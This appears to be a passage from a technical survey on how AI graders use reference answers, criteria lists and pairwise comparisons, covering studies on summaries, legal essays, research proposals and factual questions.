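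The grader needs only the small part of the source that is relevant to each claim. On 166 answers that a system had written from retrieved passages, a grader given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as a grader given the full passages. It made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. When the grader had the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each complaint, it made 2.88 false complaints per error-free answer.

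A source from a different question did harm in the same way as the reference summary. In a larger test on the same kind of answers, it raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the correct source lowered them to 7.5. Both the wrong source and the reference summary were plausible texts that lacked the support the grader was checking for.

Even the right source doesn't always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the grader found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points, respectively, when it was given the original. A grader can also use a source to check only part of what makes a response good. Two summaries can both be faithful to an article while one leaves out the main event, and a request for a poem has no source to check against.

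### Stating the requirements

A list of requirements can reduce false complaints by specifying what counts as an error. On the 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues tried giving the grader every combination of the question, the source and a list of requirements. On average, the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points. The list removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer, more than the source or the question did. However, the list hardly helped the grader find errors when the source was present, and the grader missed more errors with the list when the source was absent.

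This breakdown is tentative, because the researchers arrived at the three-factor result only after their prediction of how four factors would rank had failed.

A generic list was less helpful on IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. When the grader used a list of 25 types of requirement, it found 7.7 percentage points more violations, but its false-alarm rate rose by 19 points. Each listed type that an instruction doesn't mention gives the grader another chance to report a violation that isn't there.

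Nobody has tested giving a grader both a list of requirements and a reference summary. A line in the list such as "the summary need not mention the same facts as the reference" might prevent the false alarms on news summaries, or the grader might still rely on the reference.

False alarms do more damage when a model acts on them. In another experiment on IFEval, a grader that saw only the responses wrote complaints about them, and the models that had written the responses then revised them. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas it rose to 87% when the researchers only told the models to revise. The grader's complaints led the models to break 331 requirements they had met, 185 of which the grader had wrongly reported as violations. No grader in this experiment had a reference, but a reference that makes a grader flag twice as many correct sentences would carry the same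 risk.

### Choosing the better of two responses

References look much more useful in an experiment on pairwise grading. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models pick the better of two responses and compared their picks with those of human annotators. The 1,385 pairs came from five existing datasets. Two of these, LLMBar-Natural and LLMBar-Adversarial, test whether a response follows its instruction. In each adversarial pair, the worse response has some superficial appeal, such as better formatting. The other three datasets cover conversations (MT-Bench), summaries written to specific instructions (InstruSum) and tasks such as rewriting and extraction (HREF). GPT-4o wrote the references.

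The researchers tried their own prompt and prompts from two earlier papers, each with and without a reference. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the annotators', averaged over the 11 graders.

| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's, no reference | 83.1 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
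| LLMBar's, reference | 85.5 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| HREF's, no reference | 84.1 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| HREF's, reference | 85.3 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Shi and colleagues', no reference | 83.4 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Shi and colleagues', reference | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

Adding the reference raised average agreement by 1.7 points with LLMBar's prompt, 2.3 with HREF's and 5.4 with the new one. LLMBar's prompt only labels the reference as the work of a strong AI assistant. The new prompt presents the reference as correct and tells the grader to check facts against it, compare how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it.

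Shi and colleagues conclude that graders need explicit guidance on how to use a reference. The comparison supports this but doesn't show which instruction made the difference. HREF's prompt also instructs the grader to compare the responses with the reference for format, accuracy and natural language, yet adding a reference helped it much less. The new prompt gained more partly because it started lower. On MT-Bench, it scored 70.9% without a reference and 76.7% with one, which is about what HREF's prompt scored without a reference.

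Weaker graders gained most from reference answers. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.3 points and Qwen 2.5 14B lost 0.9. GPT-4o, grading with references it had written itself, rose from 86.8% to 87.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving weak graders a stronger model's knowledge of the task, which strong graders already have.

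The choice of pairs probably favours references too. Shi and colleagues kept only the InstruSum pairs on which every annotator agreed, and they left out HREF's brainstorming and open question-answering tasks, partly because those were more subjective. These exclusions make the human choices more reliable, but they also remove many cases in which two very different responses are equally good. The results show that a reference helps a grader recognise a clear winner on open-ended tasks, but they are weaker evidence about close calls.

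Shi and colleagues then used the graders for training. They first trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to imitate 60,000 responses by DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote five responses to every instruction, compared them in pairs, and trained on the difference between its best and worst. Llama scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard when it had DeepSeek's response as a reference during the comparisons, and 67.5 and 53.8 when it didn't. The reference raised Qwen's scores by 4.9 and 2.3 points. Both models benefited substantially in coding and mathematics, but Qwen benefited less in creative tasks. Both benchmarks use AI graders, so the gains don't directly show that people would prefer the responses.

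### Why one reference misled and the other helped

With Shi and colleagues' prompt, the reference improved choices between InstruSum summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%, so summarisation itself doesn't explain the false alarms in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. Each InstruSum task includes the article, so the graders probably had both the article and a reference, the same combination that raised false alarms in that experiment.

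However, Kumar and colleagues' grader had to decide whether each sentence contained an error, while Shi and colleagues' graders only had to choose the better of two responses. If both summaries of the bridge article mention the £4 million and the reference doesn't, a grader may wrongly penalise both and still choose the better one. A reference that makes a grader too harsh on everything can therefore make its error reports unreliable without affecting its choices. Ma and colleagues found something similar with mathematical proofs, where adding a reference changed the marks more than the ranking.

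Shi and colleagues partly tested this by having the graders score each response separately from 1 to 5. With a reference, average agreement rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, so the benefit doesn't depend on seeing two responses side by side. But they still measured agreement by checking which response in a pair got the higher score. Like a correlation, this measure can't detect a change that affects every score equally, so it doesn't show whether the scores became more accurate.

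The experiments also measured different qualities. A grader needs the article to judge whether a sentence is faithful to it, because a fact missing from the reference summary may still be in the article. Annotators who choose the better response also consider whether it follows the instruction, covers the right things and avoids padding, and a good reference helps them judge all of these. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking the same graders, with the same references, first which summary is more faithful and then which is better overall.

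The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. Kumar and colleagues changed only the block of material between prompts, so the grader got no advice about how far a good summary might differ from the reference. Shi and colleagues showed that advice matters for choosing between responses, but they didn't test their prompt on error detection. Wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding a reference to the two older prompts didn't make choices between InstruSum summaries any worse. Moreover, the new prompt's instruction to discourage extra content would lead a grader to object to the £4 million. That instruction may have helped in these pairs because the worse response often contained something the user hadn't asked for.

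### Making a reference less restrictive

Several references would cover more of the acceptable answers than one. Shi and colleagues had each grader choose between the same two responses several times, using a reference from a different model each time, and took the majority choice. Average agreement with the annotators rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five.

Graders did worse with three references in one prompt than with a single reference. On four of the datasets, agreement was 78.2% with a single reference and the main prompt, 76.2% when graders were asked which response was closer to the three references overall, and 74.8% when they were asked which response best matched any one of the three. The last rule did worst, even though it is the obvious one to use when several answers are acceptable. The prompts also differed in other ways, and graders may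 have trouble keeping five long texts apart. All the references came from AI models, which may tend to produce similar content, so even three references could leave out much of what a good human response would include.

A grader can also follow a fixed reference too closely. Shi and colleagues tested a variant of their prompt that asked which response was more similar to the reference. The 11 open models averaged 77.7% with this instruction, well above their result without a reference, but GPT-4o fell from 86.8% without a reference to 84.6%. Matching responses to a good example may help a weak grader, whose own judgment is less reliable, but may hurt a strong one by keeping it from using its own knowledge.

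*RevisEval* (2025) instead generates a new reference adapted to each response. For the bridge article, the adapted reference could mention the cost if the response did, so the grader would no longer treat the choice of facts as a mistake and would only have to compare the figures. But if the model that adapts the reference doesn't detect that £14 million is wrong, it may copy the figure into the reference, and the grader will find that the two match. The method therefore seems better suited to handling differences in content and style than to catching errors the model misses.

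A user could also tell the grader to use the reference only for facts and to ignore its length, organisation and choice of content. Shi and colleagues' prompt tells the grader to check facts but also to match the reference more generally, so their results don't show what a facts-only rule would do. Under such a rule, the grader wouldn't penalise a response for adding the correct cost, but it couldn't catch an invented cost without the article or its own knowledge.

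### Long legal essays

German law exams ask for a long written opinion on a case, and a sound opinion can differ from the reference solution in its arguments, its emphasis and sometimes its conclusion. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 practice cases in public law, with reference solutions that average 7,080 words. Thirty-two AI models wrote opinions on the cases. Three open models scored every opinion from 0 to 100 against the reference solution, and the researchers took the median of the three scores.

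They also gave the graders three control answers for each case. The reference solution scored 100 on all 81 cases. A reference solution to a different case scored 0, even though an expert had written it in the proper style, and so did an answer that repeated the facts of the case. Zubaer and colleagues point out that these are easy controls, because a grader with the right solution in its prompt needs no legal judgment to spot a solution to the wrong case. The controls show that the graders don't give marks merely for legal style, but they don't show how fairly the graders score answers between these extremes. A second expert's sound solution to the same case would be a more demanding control, since it would directly measure how many marks an answer loses for taking a different route.

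The graders were instructed to credit departures from the reference only if they were legally sound. Ma and colleagues gave their proof graders a similar instruction to accept other valid routes, with mixed results. Following the legal instruction requires a grader to know enough law to judge an argument when the reference offers little help. When the three GPBam graders wrote opinions themselves, they scored only between 30 and 44, yet they had to judge the work of Claude Opus 5, which scored 76. Their average scores for Claude's opinions were 70, 74 and 90, while their averages for each of the four weakest models differed by less than 5 points. The graders agreed more closely on the weakest models partly because very poor opinions all score close to 0. The same pattern would also be expected if graders agree on which opinions fail to match the reference but disagree about good opinions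 that depart from it.

The ranking of the models still seems to reflect legal knowledge. Models that cited more of the same provisions as the reference solutions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.94, though some correlation was expected because the graders were told to compare citations. Essay scores also had a correlation of 0.81 with results on a separate task that doesn't depend on the reference solutions, in which the models recited the provisions that German courts cite most often. However, a grader can rank models of very different ability well and still undervalue an unusual but sound opinion.

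*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's marks for legal case solutions with those of human reviewers. The model had the reference solution and a list of ten criteria covering, among other things, the result, the legal basis, the application of the law to the facts and the presentation. Three reviewers independently marked each of 45 solutions with the same criteria. The model's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its average mark was almost identical to theirs. Agreement between the model and the reviewers on whether a solution passed had a kappa of 0.60.

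They then checked whether the grader favoured solutions that shared more words with the reference. Reviewers also gave such solutions higher marks, so the researchers compared the grader's mark with the reviewers' average. The more a solution overlapped with the reference, the lower the grader's mark was relative to theirs. That is evidence against a preference for the reference's wording, but the same pattern could also appear if the grader used a narrower range of marks than the reviewers. It would then give the best solutions too little credit, and those tended to overlap most with the reference.

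An answer can also share the reference's wording but follow a different line of argument. Nagl and colleagues report that the remaining disagreements between grader and reviewers were concentrated on presentation and on conclusions reached by a different route from the reference solution's. The grader and reviewers also agreed less on solutions written by models than on those written by people, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.76 for whether the result was correct. The grader always had the reference solution, so the figures don't show whether it would have judged the alternative routes better or worse without one.

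## When does a grader do as well or better with neither?

A grader might do better without a reference answer if the reference can make it undervalue a sound opinion that takes a different approach. A criteria list can cause a similar problem, because a response gets no credit for strengths the list's writer left out. But graders do badly without either aid on questions they can't solve, so the case for using neither rests on work whose quality experts can recognize but struggle to define, such as legal advice and research ideas.

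### The case for open judgment

Suppose a lawyer writes a memo for a client who wants to sell her company. A criteria list might require the memo to name the three contracts that need someone else's consent, cite the clauses and give the deadlines. Two memos could do all of this and get full marks. One starts with the landlord, whose refusal would stop the sale, and recommends calling him this week. The other lists the contracts alphabetically. An experienced lawyer would prefer the first memo and could explain why after reading both, but the criteria list could reward that difference only if its writer had foreseen it.

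People who write lists therefore tend to include what they can state in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to persuasive force, strategic judgment and depth of analysis as qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list. They also cite research on a halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression of a text influences the marks for each criterion. If this happens, marks given with a list still partly reflect the overall impression.

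Comparison may also suit people better than scoring. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one alone. Later research on school essays found that markers who compared essays in pairs could be as reliable as markers who used criteria, with less mental effort.

A reference or list may also give a strong grader little information it doesn't already have. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, references helped weak graders much more than strong ones, and Dücker and colleagues' grader became no more accurate with written guidance on banking conventions. The second result supports this only partly, because that grader still had a detailed list of criteria.

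### Thirty legal tasks judged two ways

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge Claude Opus 4.6's work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause or preparing questions for jurors. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set built by the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers instructed the model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They treated these intended levels as the correct ranking of the work.

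For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with a criteria list or chose the better response in each of the three pairs. Legal experts had written a separate list of 2 to 26 criteria for every task, including deductions for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Pairwise choices | Criteria scores |
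|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the individual judgments, the researchers treated the higher-scoring response as the grader's choice and counted a tie as half right. Guessing would give 50% on this measure.

The rank correlation makes the gap look much larger because it combines the lawyers' judgments on each task before comparing them with the intended order. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a typical task. If each of them independently makes the right choice 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

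Averaging helps much less if the criteria don't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent responses earned more points than good ones on 13.3% of the comparisons and fewer on 11.1%. That would happen if the lists covered things that all three versions did equally well. Most of the criteria they examined were relevant, since 80% of the 84 matched one of the six qualities, most often completeness.

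### The model graders' results

The researchers also ran eight AI graders on the same work, and all eight matched the intended order more often when choosing between two responses. The table shows five of these graders, with the lawyers for comparison.

| Grader | Pairwise choices | Criteria scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
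| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Four of these five graders did worse than chance with the criteria. For GPT-5.4, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.421 for choices and −0.250 for criteria scores.

GPT-5.4's low result came largely from the deductions. Its average points for meeting criteria rose with each quality level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent responses scored lowest. One possible reason is that the excellent responses were longer and gave the grader more places to find fault.

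Yang and colleagues then left out the deductions and checked how often GPT-5.4's average scores put two levels of the same task in the intended order. Averaged over the three pairs of levels, the rate rose from 37% to 71%, the same as for its pairwise choices. So GPT-5.4 could separate the levels about as well with the lists as without them, once the deductions no longer cancelled the difference. The same change barely helped the lawyers, whose criteria scores gave the intended order 60% of the time, up from 57%, compared with 91% for their pairwise choices.

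### Was the intended order the right one?

All these figures assume that the response written to be excellent was in fact better. The researchers set the ranking when the responses were written because there was no neutral way to establish it afterward. Expert rankings would have favored pairwise grading if the experts compared responses, or criteria lists if they used criteria. Court outcomes wouldn't have worked either, since a good brief can lose because of bad facts.

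As a side effect of the built-in order, the longer response came from the higher level in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared. A grader that always picked the longer response would have beaten every lawyer and every model in the table.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had Opus 4.6 rewrite the good and intermediate responses so that they were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 pairs again. They had chosen the excellent response 70.3% of the time, but now chose it only 43.7% of the time. The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q:

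70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. About 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was therefore associated with length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the excellent response about 57% of the time, slightly above the 54.2% for criteria scores. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have affected the criteria scores too.

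The calculation also assumes that rewriting a response changed only its length. But some of the rewritten responses may have improved. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, so preferring it isn't always a bias. If the responses did improve, the intended order was no longer correct for the rewritten pairs, and the experiment can't show how well the lawyers recognised quality.

The test used lawyers, so it doesn't show how far the AI graders relied on length. Another analysis gives a hint by predicting each grader's choices from surface features such as word count, headings and lists. The predictions were more accurate for GPT-5.4-mini than for the lawyers, and least accurate for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini also matched the intended order more often than GPT-5.4, which would be surprising if that measure reflected only legal judgment.

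The results by experience don't fit the idea of tacit expertise very well either. Lawyers with 4–7 years' experience matched the intended order in 74.3% of their choices in open comparison and 55.5% of their criteria scores, while those with at least 20 years matched it in 55.7% and 50.6%. If lawyers chose well because of knowledge they couldn't write down, the most experienced should have gained the most from open comparison. The most senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or may have valued something the six qualities left out.

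### What a clean test would hold fixed

The lawyers and models in the study judged single responses with criteria and pairs of responses without them, so the advantage could come from dropping the criteria, from seeing two responses, or from both.

A clean test would have the same graders judge the same responses both one at a time and in pairs, with and without the list each time. The researchers could turn single scores into choices, as they did here, so that all four results use the same measure. The paired responses should be about equally long, and they should have different strengths, because real drafts are rarely better in every respect. Yang and colleagues tried mixed strengths with GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap, 58% for choices and 45% for criteria scores, but the two methods still differed both in whether the grader used the list and in whether it saw the responses in pairs.

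The hardest part would be establishing which response is better. Planting errors in good work, as Ospanov and colleagues did with proofs, ensures that the original is better than the altered version, but it only works for faults that someone can state. It wouldn't test the qualities that are supposed to make open judgment valuable.

Some earlier results cover parts of this test. Yamauchi and colleagues' graders, which scored one response at a time, agreed less with people when they didn't have the detailed criteria. The advantage in the legal study may therefore come mostly from comparing two responses, or from weaknesses in that study's criteria lists.

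### Why single scores are weak without a reference

A grader that sees only one response has nothing to compare it with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the ratings lost information because they bunched near the top of the scale and changed between runs. Each of the 12 graders rated every response ten times. Even the most consistent graders gave their most common rating in only 70–80% of the runs, and some did so in only 40–50%. On a ten-point scale, Qwen 2.5 70B's ratings averaged between 7 and 8 for the responses that the dataset marked as worse.

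When most ratings fall on two or three numbers, many responses tie. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher rating than the other in 50.1% of pairs, an equal rating in 42.5%, and a lower rating in 7.4%. A ten-point scale cut the ties to 27.1%. The preferred response then rated higher in 61.2% of pairs and lower in 11.7%, so most of the broken ties matched GPT-4's preference. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 and don't show which response people would choose.

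The paper's remedy is to use information that the grader normally discards. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number. Instead of drawing one number at random, a user can average them all, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ i × p(i).

Suppose a grader gives one response a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9, and gives another response probabilities of 90% and 10%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but weighting each rating by its probability gives scores of 8.4 and 8.1. These weighted scores don't change between runs and rarely tie.

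The researchers also tried asking the grader whether a response was good and using its probability of "yes" as the score. In a third method, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from the grader's internal activations. Across tests where the grader had to rank a better response above a worse one, the two probability methods matched ordinary ten-point ratings or beat them by up to 5 percentage points on average. The probes helped where a grader's probabilities were unreliable, as with Qwen3 14B.

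The gains were smaller for the scores themselves. For the strongest graders, ordinary ten-point ratings and weighted scores both correlated at about 0.6 with human or GPT-4 ratings. The "yes" probabilities did clearly worse because most of them were close to 0 or 1. The methods also need access to a model's probabilities or activations, and a score can be wrong even if it never changes.

### Choosing between research proposals

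Judging research ideas seems well suited to a grader with neither a reference answer nor a criteria list, because researchers often talk about taste but can rarely define it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

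The graders had no reference, but they had the generic guide the human researchers used. It defines a 1 as a typical idea from a language model and a 5 as one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. It also says to penalise ideas that published work already covers, ignore details that are easy to fix, and disregard how well a proposal answers the question. The prompt told the graders to predict a particular researcher's score. Half the time, the graders also saw the questions behind the proposals.

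Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, a grader that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and if 19 graders all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it did more than guess.

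The researchers also removed the guide and kept the pairs the same, which supplies one of the comparisons missing from the legal study.

| Grader | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

Across all 19 models, average accuracy rose from about 47% to 52% with the guide, and 15 models improved. None of the five models in the table did better with open judgment. Part of the gain may have come about because the human researchers used the same guide, and most of the differences for individual models are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the result counts against the idea that capable graders already know what matters.

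Showing the grader two proposals at once instead of one made little difference. With the guide, Fable 5 ranked the preferred proposal first in 58% of the pairs when it scored each proposal separately, and in 60% when it saw both. Perhaps comparison helps less when the grader doesn't know what to look for, or the test is too small to show a benefit.

Examples might convey taste that a written guide can't. Instead of the guide, Baig and colleagues gave the graders other proposals with the researchers' scores and comments. Kimi K3 rose from 58% to 65%, while Opus 5 fell from 46% to 35%. In their written explanations, the graders often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

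The graders gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the guide told them not to. The question was the main factor in their explanations in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, and in 5% when they answered different ones. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right.

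The human figure of 77% also needs some caution, because it comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals and covers only pairs chosen for clear preferences. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and it rose further when the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in score. A few proposals also appear in many pairs. Without the four most common proposals, 52 pairs remain, on which the estimate for humans is about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%.

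Newer models weren't clearly better on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the 19, scored 51%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56%. But on the 52 remaining pairs, Opus 5 scored 56% and Haiku only 40%, so Haiku's lead came from its choices on a few proposals that appear repeatedly.

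## How good must the reference or criteria be, and who can write them?

In the test on research proposals, even a short generic guide made most graders slightly more accurate. But a reference answer or criteria list can make a grader less accurate, because the grader may repeat the writer's errors and omissions. People and models both make mistakes when they write references and criteria, but they make different ones.

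### Wrong, outdated and incomplete

A wrong reference makes a grader reject correct responses, as with GPT-4's faulty answer to the triangle problem. An outdated reference causes the same error but is harder to notice. For example, 19 countries used the euro in 2022. Croatia and Bulgaria have joined since then, so the correct answer in 2026 is 21, but a grader that relies on a 2022 reference will mark it wrong.

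*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied such errors on short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Of 624 responses, a grader that saw only the accepted answers passed 5 wrong ones and failed 66 correct ones, mostly because the lists were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore strong evidence that a response was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

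The researchers built a grader called FactForm around this difference. It normally accepts any response that matches the reference. If one doesn't match, FactForm consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. It searches for those facts using only the question, so a wrong response can't influence the search.

The test of FactForm used 998 new responses. Annotators labelled 400 of these by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. On average, a grader that marked responses correct or incorrect using only the accepted answers took 20% of the marks away from correct responses and gave 3% to wrong ones. FactForm took away 8% and gave 7%, so it suits uses where failing a correct response is the worse error.

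Errors that mostly go in one direction can also mislead later decisions. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues labelled 141 responses with a program that required an exact match. The program marked 48 of the 115 correct responses wrong. They had used labels of this kind to choose how a system should adjust its stated confidence. If the system gave only answers it was at least 80% confident in, this adjustment made it withhold 57 more correct answers out of every 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. The harm was smaller on new questions and could have been due to chance there.

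With longer responses, an incomplete reference can make a grader penalise correct additions, as happened with the news summaries. An incomplete criteria list can let errors through, because the grader isn't told to check for them. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The list checked only the name of the capital, so the response got full marks.

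Their remedy is to search for such gaps before anyone uses the list. A model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and a second check confirms the fault. Another step then revises the list, and the revision counts only if it lowers the bad response's score. After up to seven rounds, graders using the revised lists picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for lists that the same model had written in one attempt. That model also wrote the bad responses and confirmed their faults, so the method can't find gaps that the model doesn't recognise.

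### When the grader overrules the reference

A grader can also fail to follow the reference it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. They used about 1,000 questions from each of three question sets and 450 from a fourth. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland.

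Thirteen graders then judged one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference the grader was given, even if that reference was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random replacements. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

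The table shows how often five graders accepted each kind of response on SciQ when they had a random wrong reference. A grader that followed the reference perfectly would score 100% and 0%, and one that used only its own correct knowledge would score 0% and 100%.

| Grader | Accepted the response that matched the wrong reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
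| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to graders relying too heavily on their own knowledge. That explanation fits Qwen 2.5 72B well, but GPT-4o also rejected the true answers. GPT-4o seems to have accepted a response only if it agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge, and almost no response could agree with both when they conflicted.

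Larger models within a family weren't consistently better at following the reference, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B were much better at this than the other graders in the table.

The researchers tried several prompts to fix the problem in GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when they replaced the reference.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
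|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Shown examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference helped in every column, but most of the drop remained. Having it reason before giving a verdict helped with plausible replacements, but made results with random ones worse on SciQ and two of the other three question sets. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had drawn on its own knowledge. For instance, when the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan.

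Few real references are that absurd, and another part of the experiment is more reassuring. The researchers took questions on which a grader's own answer had disagreed with the original reference, and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, so graders seem able to follow a real reference that contradicts their own answer. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that human references helped most on questions the grader had failed. Graders also followed replaced references more closely on facts that change quickly, probably because they hold weaker beliefs about them.

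Graders may rarely overrule the reference in ordinary use. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand and found one error, in which the grader had ignored the reference. The question was vague ("The cat in the hat boy and girl?"), and the response had correctly answered a different reading of it than the reference did. With only 30 verdicts, the true error rate could easily be below 1% or above 10%.

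### Criteria written by people and by models

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets in which people had marked the better response in each pair. Two annotators independently wrote a criteria list for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most lists had four to six yes-or-no items.

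Each grader then chose between the responses using no list, a list it had written, and the human list. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

| Grader | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
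| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The human lists beat the graders' own lists by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap was about as large for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-4o-mini, so a more capable grader didn't make up for a poor list. GPT-4o-mini also did no better with more computation, scoring 48.0% when it drew on four generated lists and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human list, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

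Five methods of generating criteria recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria people had considered essential, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, but many of these set strict requirements for things the user hadn't asked for.

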